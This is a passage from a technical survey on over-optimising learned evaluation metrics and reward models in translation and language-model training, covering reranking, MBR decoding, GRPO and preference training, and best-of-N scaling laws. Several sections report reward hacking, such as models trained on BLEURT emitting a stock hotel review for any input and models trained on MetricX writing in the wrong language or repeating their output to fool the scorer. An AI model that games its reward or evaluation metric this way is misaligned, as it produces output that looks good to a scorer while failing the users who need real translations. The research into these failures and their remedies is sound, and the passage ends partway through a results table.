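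Language-model judges rate extracts much lower than summaries written by a language model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) used four small open models to compare such summaries with extracts from four older methods, including LexRank, which picks sentences that resemble many others in the document. Three of the judges chose the language model's summary in all 1,000 comparisons with each method. The fourth did the same, except that it chose the LexRank extract 30 times. The paper interprets this as a real difference in quality. That may be right for these old methods, but a result of 1,000 to 0 could also reflect a bias against copied text.

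Language-model judges may be biased towards machine-written summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected over 94,000 judgements by language models and found that they favoured machine-written summaries over human ones more strongly when the two shared fewer word sequences. But *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that, after excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries, language-model judges preferred human summaries to those of five models in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Human raters broadly agreed with the judges, and both found the models' summaries polished but less informative.

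None of these three studies searched for extracts that a judge would score highly, so they can't show whether greedy extraction would exploit a judge's mistakes. To test this, people could compare such extracts with opening sentences of equal length from the same documents, which should include more than news articles.

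## What happens when a model is trained on the metric?

Reranking and MBR decoding choose among texts that a model has already written. A developer can instead use the metric's scores to change the model's weights.

Training can change the output much more than selection can. If the original model writes a certain text with probability $p$, the best of $N$ samples will be that text with probability at most $Np$, because the text must be among the samples. With 1,024 samples, a mistake that the original model makes once in a million outputs can therefore appear in at most about 0.1% of selected outputs. Training has no such limit, and over thousands of small steps it can turn a text that the original model would almost never have written into the usual output.

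### How scores change the weights

The aim is to find the weights $\theta$ that give the highest expected score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[M(x, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a source text from the training data, $y$ is an output that the current model generates for it, and $M$ is the metric, which may also use a reference. Minimum risk training turns the same aim into a loss to minimise. It weights each output's shortfall in score by the output's probability and sums the results over a small set of candidates, because there are too many possible texts to list. Reinforcement learning samples outputs and uses the score as a reward.

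Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, use a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). One step works like this:

1. The current model generates eight translations of a sentence.
2. The metric scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the translation's advantage.
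4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make translations with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A cap keeps the change small.

If a group of four translations scores 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.799, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.801 would give the same advantages, although differences that small are probably noise. Random noise tends to cancel out over many steps, but a systematic preference pushes the weights the same way every time.

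Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the reward is the plain score, the ideal compromise between score and penalty is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{M(x,y)/\beta}$$

Liu and colleagues use $\beta = 0.01$. At this value, if one text scores 0.1 higher than another, its relative probability is multiplied by about 22,000. GRPO rescales the scores, so this isn't a prediction for their experiment, but it shows that a small penalty allows very unusual text.

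Before learned metrics were common, developers trained translation models to raise scores on other metrics. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of an English–French system by 0.81 points, to 41.16, but that it "barely improves the human impression of the translation quality". The paper offers three possible reasons: people compared only 500 examples, the BLEU gain may have been too small for them to notice, and BLEU may not match what they value. The result is weak evidence of over-optimisation because it doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

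### A hotel review for every sentence

The clearest collapse came from a learned metric. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried six metrics as training targets. They trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, then continued with minimum risk training, using 12 beam-search candidates per sentence. They kept the version of each model that scored highest on the metric it was trained on. The table gives the percentage change in each score for English–German. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

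| Trained on | Change in that metric | BLEU | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | +4.3% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% | −397% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% | +3% | +19% |

The model trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced one of two German texts that praise a hotel's location and helpful staff and differ only in one capital letter. Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because BLEURT rates them highly against any reference. The hotel review scored 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

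BARTScore had the same weakness. For English–German, it scores a translation by its probability under a multilingual language model, much as Prism-src does. For German–English, it compares the output with the reference, and training on it produced a model that often repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

A reranker would rarely find the hotel review among its candidates, but training can find it because all inputs share the same weights. A correct translation is different for every source, so the model has to learn how to produce each one. Because the hotel review scores well against every reference, every training example pushes the weights towards it.

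The model also had to be able to write the text. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German training data, which probably made such sentences easy to generate. They suspect that BLEURT's training data shares this bias, but they didn't retrain either model without the reviews to check.

Training on BLEURT was not always harmful. In all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT. Those models reached their best BLEURT score within 550 steps, while the English–German model took 5,750. The learned metrics also improved together early in the English–German training, before the collapse. Stopping early might therefore have prevented the worst damage, but the BLEURT score did not show that training should stop.

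Yan and colleagues tested two remedies on the English–German model. One mixes minimum risk training with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for giving the words of the human translation a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the learned metrics improved and the others stayed stable. Training now penalises the model for producing a hotel review, because learning to do so makes the words of the real translation less probable.

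Their other remedy is to train on two metrics together. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET stopped the repetition. With BLEURT alone, the entropy of the outputs, which measures their variety, had fallen to 6.58 bits, about what 96 equally common sentences would give. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, reached when no two outputs are the same.

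Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Neither score is an independent check, because COMET was one of the training targets and UniTE uses the same pretrained model as COMET. Nobody rated the translations, and without ratings it isn't clear that they improved, although the collapse is obvious. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw that all the metrics share.

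### Translations in the wrong language

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from. They trained on untranslated text alone, so they needed a reference-free metric for the reward and used the largest version of MetricX-24. Scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best.

The trained models learned several ways to score well without translating properly, a problem known as reward hacking. One example sentence is about the founder of the company Ring, who couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage. The model should have translated it into Chinese, but an English paraphrase scored −0.66 and a Japanese translation −3.59, both higher than the −3.70 for a Chinese translation with invented details.

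The smallest model learned to write its translation twice in every output, which larger models did not do. MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference and receives all its inputs as one string of text, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly.

Liu and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. An output in the wrong language now gets −25, whatever its MetricX score. Any other output gets

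$$r = r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20\, r_{\text{align}}$$

where $r_{\text{align}}$ measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. An embedding model finds pairs of words with similar meanings. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number in the source. The alignment score is their harmonic mean. If a 20-word source and a 20-word translation have 18 matches, the score is 0.90. Ten extra words with no counterpart in the source would lower it to 0.72, which costs 3.6 points of reward.

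The new term created another loophole, because a source word copied into the translation matches itself. Liu and colleagues therefore added a tool that finds and masks passages in another language before the alignment is scored.

The rewards were compared by using each to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual language model. The last two columns cover translation from the main test languages into many others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU for multilingual text, and any output in the wrong language gets the minimum xCOMET score.

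| Reward used in training | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check fixed the most visible failure, but spBLEU stayed below its starting value until the reward also included word alignment. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to translations that add too much. That can't be the whole explanation, since the starting model's translations were even longer and had a higher spBLEU. The final model's translations were close in average length to the human translations, which averaged 62.0 tokens.

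A developer who trusted xCOMET would have chosen the version without alignment. The metrics also disagreed when Liu and colleagues varied the weight on alignment. Raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 on their validation data, but made the MetricX and xCOMET scores slightly worse. They chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than the learned metrics after training against one. At 25, all three scores were worse than at 20, so the weight needs careful tuning.

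Native speakers compared the final model's translations with the starting model's. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the final model's in 42% of cases and the starting model's in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. This is good evidence that training with the full reward improved the translations. Nobody rated the model trained on MetricX alone, but there was little need because 92% of its output was in the wrong language.

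### Adding BLEU to the reward

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a less obvious case of reward hacking. They used GRPO to train language models that reason about a text before translating it. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only measure of quality in the reward, that metric's score rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. They plot the decline but don't give its start and end values.

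A fall in BLEU doesn't prove hacking, since raters in a 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues preferred translations with lower BLEU scores. Copied source words would be a real failure, but Ye and colleagues don't report how common they were, and nobody rated the outputs from the COMET-only training.

Their solution was to add BLEU and COMET together, each on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU limits how far the wording can drift from the human translation, and COMET gives credit for meaning that BLEU misses. With this sum as the reward, both scores rose. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi on familiar subject areas was 61.99 before any of the new training, 62.47 after training on examples of reasoning, and 64.77 after reinforcement learning as well.

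The human ratings are less favourable than the automatic scores. On that average, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 66.62, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 at 66.23 and DeepSeek-R1 at 65.40. Three professional translators compared its output with that of the two DeepSeek models on 100 Chinese–English examples covering both directions. They preferred DeepSeek-R1 in 47% of comparisons and the new model in 41%. Against DeepSeek-V3 the split was 40.5% to 27.5%.

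The result for DeepSeek-R1 could easily be due to chance, and the ratings covered fewer languages and subjects than the automatic scores. But one would expect this reversal from metric interference, which occurs when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. Two of the three metrics in the average were also in the reward, and the third is closely related to COMET. Shy-hunyuan-MT had a similar reversal at WMT 2025.

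### Can training do better than reranking?

Training on a learned metric doesn't have to end in collapse. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, compared it directly with reranking and MBR decoding. They started from T5, a general text-generation model, fine-tuned it on human translations that COMET-QE had rated highly, and then applied reinforcement learning. Reranking and MBR decoding chose from 100 candidates. These are the English–German results:

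| Method | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 42.0 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.45 |
| Training on COMET-QE | 44.7 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 35.96 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 53.8 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 31.46 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 47.9 | 88.0 | 76.5 | 33.58 |
| Training on COMET-QE, then MBR with COMET | 50.1 | 88.2 | 77.2 | 34.61 |

Training raised COMET-QE without lowering the other scores, and Ramos and colleagues conclude from this that it generalises better than reranking. But training raised COMET-QE less than a quarter as much as reranking did, so the two methods did not optimise the metric equally hard. Optimising the metric less may do less damage with either method.

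The advantage over MBR decoding also appears mostly on BLEU and other lexical metrics. MBR decoding scored higher on BLEURT, and combining it with training scored higher still. The BLEURT ranking was the same for English–French, except that reranking with COMET-QE lowered the score from 68.1 to 66.2. All these comparisons use automatic metrics, so they can't establish which translations people would prefer.

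The time saving is much clearer. Training with COMET as the reward took 288 minutes, and the trained model then translated 2,999 sentences in 5 minutes. MBR decoding took 212 minutes for the same sentences. At those rates, training a model and translating with it takes less total time than MBR decoding beyond about 4,200 sentences.

The experiments differ in too many ways to say for certain why MetricX-24 caused a collapse for Liu and colleagues while COMET-QE caused none for Ramos and colleagues. Ramos and colleagues generated the training outputs by beam search, which explores less than sampling, and they worked with two well-resourced language pairs. Liu and colleagues trained one model on 1,016 language directions, and it already wrote in the wrong language 7.67% of the time, so reinforcement learning had many examples of that mistake to reward.

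With a better reward, reinforcement learning outperformed selection in a comparison by Liu and colleagues. For selection, they drew 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest full reward and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. This raised the average spBLEU from 17.27 to 18.82, while reinforcement learning with the same reward raised it to 19.49.

### Learning from pairs of translations

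Preference alignment uses the metric only to label training data. The metric scores several existing translations of a sentence, and the developer marks a high-scoring one as chosen, $y^c$, and a low-scoring one as rejected, $y^r$. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, studied a version called contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). For each pair, it minimises

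$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{p_\theta(y^r \mid x)}\right) - \log p_\theta(y^c \mid x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ here controls how strongly the ratio counts. The first term makes the chosen translation more probable relative to the rejected one. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen translation. The metric never scores what the model writes during training, so the model can't discover a new trick and get rewarded for it. For the same reason, nothing in the data corrects the model if it drifts towards text that is in neither column.

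Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained ALMA-13B, a language model specialised in translation, on about 20,000 sentences. Each sentence had three candidate translations, one by ALMA-13B itself, one by GPT-4 and a human reference. For the results in the table below, the researchers used xCOMET-QE to choose between them. The scores are for translation out of English.

| Training | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
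|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen translations only | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO without human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO on the model's own samples, tuned | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

CPO raised the learned metrics more than fine-tuning did but lowered chrF, a lexical metric that counts shared character sequences. All three scores rose for translation into English, however. Leaving out the human references removed the loss in chrF and most of the gain in CometKiwi.

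In the oddest result, training on preference pairs labelled with chrF itself lowered the chrF score into English from 58.53 to 45.32. The reference was always the chosen translation in these pairs, because it matches itself perfectly. Without the references, the score rose to 60.63. Preference alignment can therefore fail even to raise the metric it targets, which is a different problem from over-optimisation.

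The last row of the table is for training without outside translations. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues drew 50 samples per sentence from the starting model and picked both the chosen and the rejected translation from those. CPO worked best when the chosen translation scored about 5% above the model's usual output and the rejected one about 10% below it. With those settings, the learned-metric scores nearly matched or slightly exceeded those from the mixed pool, and chrF fell much less. They suggest that samples from one model share similar wording, which limits how far the style can shift. They didn't collect human ratings, so it is unclear whether the lower chrF scores reflect worse translations or only less familiar wording.

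## Do reward models and language-model judges fail in the same way?

A reward model is a learned metric for general text. It takes a prompt and a response, which might be a summary, a program or advice about a job, and returns a number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

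$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

A language-model judge is a general language model given a text and written instructions for grading it. It needs no training on human ratings, though some developers fine-tune a model for the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes using a reward model to keep the best of $N$ responses as reranking, and the same term applies when a judge does the scoring.

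### A large model in place of people

Tracing how quality changes with $N$ takes human ratings at every pool size, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated the score from this "gold" model as the true quality of a response. The experiment had three steps:

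1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which response in each pair counted as preferred.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. For each $N$, the researchers kept the response with the highest proxy score and recorded its gold score.

As $N$ grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

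Gao and colleagues describe this curve in terms of how far selection shifts the output from what the language model ordinarily writes. They measure the shift by the KL divergence between the two distributions, which for best-of-$N$ depends only on $N$. On Gui and colleagues' scale of score ranks from 0 to 1, the best of $N$ has density $N u^{N-1}$ and an ordinary response has density 1. If ties are negligible, then

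$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score over an ordinary response closely follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constant $a$ is the initial gain per unit of $d$. The loss term, $b\,d^2$, is small at first but grows faster than the gain. Setting the derivative $a - 2bd$ to zero gives the peak:

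$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

At twice that distance, $d = a/b$, the gain has fallen to zero and the selected response is no better than a random one. The next table uses the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

| Candidates | KL | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
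| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten candidates give 83% of the maximum gain. Halving $b$ would move the peak from 147 candidates to about 24 million, so a developer with a moderately more robust reward model might never sample enough candidates to see a decline.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Independent random error can lower $a$ but, as in the normal model, can't make the curve turn down. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better. This explanation fits their finding that $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy models grew, though a fitted curve can't prove it.

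They chose the formula after trying several on data up to $N = 1{,}000$, so it was expected to fit that data well. The formula also held when they extended the experiment to 60,000 candidates, which was a fairer test.

### How far can the simulation be trusted?

The gold model is also a learned metric. It and the proxies started from GPT-3 models, so they may share errors, and the experiment counts any shared error as quality. The real decline could therefore be worse than the simulated one. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the set-up leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. The main reassurance is that Stiennon and colleagues had already seen human judges' ratings rise and then fall when they selected summaries with a reward model.

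KL divergence also has limits as a measure of optimisation. It works well for comparing pool sizes, but reinforcement learning in the same study used far more KL than best-of-$N$ for a similar change in gold score, and followed a different curve, $d\,(a - b \log d)$. A model can increase KL by changing its output in ways that affect neither score, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

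*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that, like CPO, train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-$N$ formula with an added constant. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise and fall than for either exact formula.

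Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the simulation with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and came from a different family than the proxies, which makes shared errors less of a concern. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score at any pool size up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. For their smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

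### What has been proved?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on how far the quality of the chosen response can fall below that of a better system. For scores between 0 and 1 and a large enough pool, leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

$\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses. The coverage coefficient $C$ is large when the generator rarely writes the kind of response the better system gives. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows with $N$, because a small average error can hide a large error on a rare response. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the reward model could be wrong by the full range of the scale on one response in 10,000, and a large enough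 pool is likely to contain such a response.

In a companion theorem, Huang and colleagues show that the second term can reflect a real shortfall. For any sufficiently large pool size, they construct a case in which the shortfall is about $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, within the limits of the scale. Because they built the case for this purpose, it doesn't imply that any particular reward model will fail.

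They also concluded that best-of-$N$ can fall short of the best possible method even with an ideal $N$. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this result comes from using squared error. Doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its squared error but not which response wins. They instead measure how often the reward model ranks two ordinary responses in the wrong order, and they judge success by win rate, the chance that the chosen response is truly better than an ordinary one. By these measures, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal. In both papers, which Block co-wrote, too large a pool can do harm.

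*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that, as $N$ grows, expected quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. A developer who found a peak could then be sure that no larger $N$ would give a higher one.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the average quality of texts at score rank $u$ is $u - u^{30}/3 + u^{1000}/10$, which satisfies its conditions. The expected quality of the best of $N$ is then

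$$V(N) = \frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{3(N+30)} + \frac{N}{10(N+1000)}$$

The value rises to 0.83 at 13 candidates, falls to 0.72 at around 400, and rises again to 0.76 at 10,000. The theorem does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. That may be common, but checking it requires knowing the quality of the very highest-scoring texts.

Khalaf and colleagues also use a simulated gold model, and in some of their runs quality rises and then falls. Their proxies had only about 44 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current reward models.

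Yano and colleagues also show that, for problems with right and wrong answers, going from one candidate to two raises accuracy exactly when the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one more than half the time. Accuracy on pairs of ordinary responses, a common way to validate a reward model, therefore predicts the start of the curve but not what happens when there are many candidates.

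Aouad and colleagues proved a limit on what preference data can achieve, whatever reward model a developer trains on it. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected gain is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the chance that a given response suits the prompt. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the data can at best identify the best suitable response among those. The theorem limits the gain but doesn't predict a decline. A scorer that made perfect use of the comparisons would simply stop improving.

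### Tasks with known answers

When a maths problem has a known answer, an experimenter can check every selected response without human raters or a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) did this in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using OASST, an open reward model, to select responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model.

| Task | Highest accuracy at any $N$ | Accuracy at $N = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
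| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The figures in the first column are slightly too high, since the highest of several noisy averages tends to be an overestimate, but that can't explain drops of 8 and 16 points. The selected responses really were wrong more often, whereas in many of the translation experiments the only sign of harm was a lower score on another metric.

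Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward model matters a lot. The researchers drew 8,192 responses per question from Phi-3-Mini, another small language model, and selected among them using OASST or one of three larger reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to an ordinary response.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH |
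|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the three larger reward models, even selecting from a pool of 8,192 gave higher accuracy than no selection. These figures don't show whether a smaller pool would have done better. Larger reward models also weren't always better, since Llama-RM beat the larger ArmoRM on two of the three tasks.

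Yano and colleagues checked whether the conditions behind such declines occur in real scores. They had several reward models score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that their theory links to a decline in large pools.

### Using a judge for MBR decoding

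In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested two language-model judges as utility metrics in translation: Prometheus 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model built for grading text, and InstructScore, which scores translations. Tower-v2-7B produced 20 English translations of each Chinese source text by epsilon sampling, and MBR decoding chose one. Higher is better for all the scores.

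| Chosen by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

MBR decoding with Prometheus 2 raised that judge's score by 0.52, from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Selecting with COMET raised the Prometheus 2 score by only 0.04. Selecting outputs with a judge therefore seems to inflate that judge's score, much as it does with translation metrics.

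The table doesn't establish that the translations got worse. No human rated these outputs, and each judge's selections also scored slightly higher with the other judge. The fall in chrF means little by itself, because people have preferred translations with much lower lexical scores. The fall in COMET is more worrying, since COMET was trained on human ratings, but the drop is less than one point.

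Other results for judges are mixed. GPT-5 captured little of the possible gain in Landesberg's test, but the two language models in Wu and colleagues' English–Russian test were much better than MetricX-24 at choosing translations. Even a judge that chooses better than a trained metric can score its own choices too highly.

### How close is the analogy with translation?

Reranking with COMET-QE is the closest parallel to best-of-$N$ with a reward model, because neither scorer has a reference to compare the text with. Either scorer can pick outputs that are worse than the generator's usual ones. In both fields, stronger generators also seem to gain less from selection. Gao and colleagues found a smaller gain for a language model with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so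 the larger one was not over-optimised sooner.

The analogy does not hold when a computer can check the answer. If each response has a 5% chance of being right, a pool of 100 contains at least one right answer 99.4% of the time. A perfect checker would find it, and adding candidates could never lower accuracy. Yano and colleagues show that a perfect checker's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of candidates, $N$. With a reward model, even in the favourable case of normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls more slowly, roughly as a power of $N$.

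When software can check whether an answer is correct, a developer can often avoid over-optimisation by replacing the reward model with that check. This doesn't work for translation, because software can check only a few parts of a translation, such as its numbers and its language, and not whether the whole conveys the meaning of the original.

Even a perfect answer checker checks only the final answer, so it can't reject a response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Huang and colleagues point out that results may differ if the goal is a correct proof rather than a correct final answer.

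The pool sizes in these experiments don't carry over to translation either. The peak depends on $a$ and $b$, which vary with the reward model and would need to be refitted for a translation metric, using human ratings of translations chosen from pools of several sizes.

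## Can other metrics reveal the inflation, or only people?

Researchers who optimise a system for one metric usually report its score on another to check for inflation, but this check can fail. In the Chinese–English experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, the translations chosen with MetricX also scored higher than greedy decoding on XCOMET-XXL, yet people rated them significantly worse.

Pombal and colleagues study the problem under the name metric interference. Normally a metric $M$ scores a system's output $h(x)$, given the source $x$ and a reference $r$. Under interference, a metric $M'$ has already influenced that output:

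$$\hat{q} = M(x,\; h(x; M'),\; r)$$

$M'$ can be $M$ itself or a metric that makes related errors. The interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished outputs, as in reranking and MBR decoding, and indirect if it has shaped the model's weights, for example because developers used it as a reward or to filter the training data.

Evaluating with a different metric solves the problem only if the two metrics share nothing beyond their connection with quality. Pombal and colleagues doubt that this holds in translation, where most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data.

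### How much inflation does a second metric remove?

The normal model of selection shows what shared errors would cost. Suppose metric A chooses the best of 100 candidates and metric B evaluates the winner. Quality and both metrics' errors have a standard deviation of 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two metrics' errors. For the winner, the expected values are

$$\mathbb{E}[S_A] = 3.55, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q] = 1.77, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_B] = 1.77\,(1 + \rho)$$

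Metric B gives the right answer on average if $\rho = 0$, but if $\rho = 0.8$ it gives 3.19, which removes only a fifth of the inflation.

A developer can't work out $\rho$ from how well the two metrics agree, because good metrics should agree. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT across individual translations. In the normal model, this could equally mean that the errors vary as much as quality does and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, or that they are independent and have a third of the variance of quality. BLEURT would be a poor check on COMET in the first case and a sound one in the second, and the developer needs human ratings to tell which is true.

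Metrics sometimes share serious errors. When Kanojia and colleagues built their pseudo-references for WMT 2026, they at first chose each translation by combining the rankings from MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms in which the identifier labelled Indonesian as Malay, but most were real. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. A third metric, xCOMET-XL, didn't expose the problem either.

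Across all the candidates, the three metrics correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87. Kanojia and colleagues found that the metrics agreed because they all separated usable translations from broken ones, not because they ranked the usable ones alike. So three metrics can agree closely and still provide little independent evidence about which of two decent translations is better.

### Choosing with COMET and checking with the rest

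Pombal and colleagues tested both kinds of interference on data from WMT 2023. For the indirect kind, they trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. They picked the 80,000 either at random or by highest score on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX.

Each metric's highest score went to the model trained on data filtered with that metric. For English–Chinese, filtering with xCOMET produced an xCOMET score of 75.27 and a COMET score of 77.51, while filtering with CometKiwi produced 74.35 and 79.28. The metrics therefore can't show which filter is best, but they mostly indicate that filtering beats random selection. Filtering with CometKiwi raised every score, including chrF (from 24.36 to 26.57), a lexical metric that is unlikely to share CometKiwi's errors.

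For the direct kind, they used MBR decoding to choose among 20 candidates from the translation model Tower-v2-7B, as in their tests of language-model judges. These are the English–Chinese results, where the effects were strongest:

| Chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
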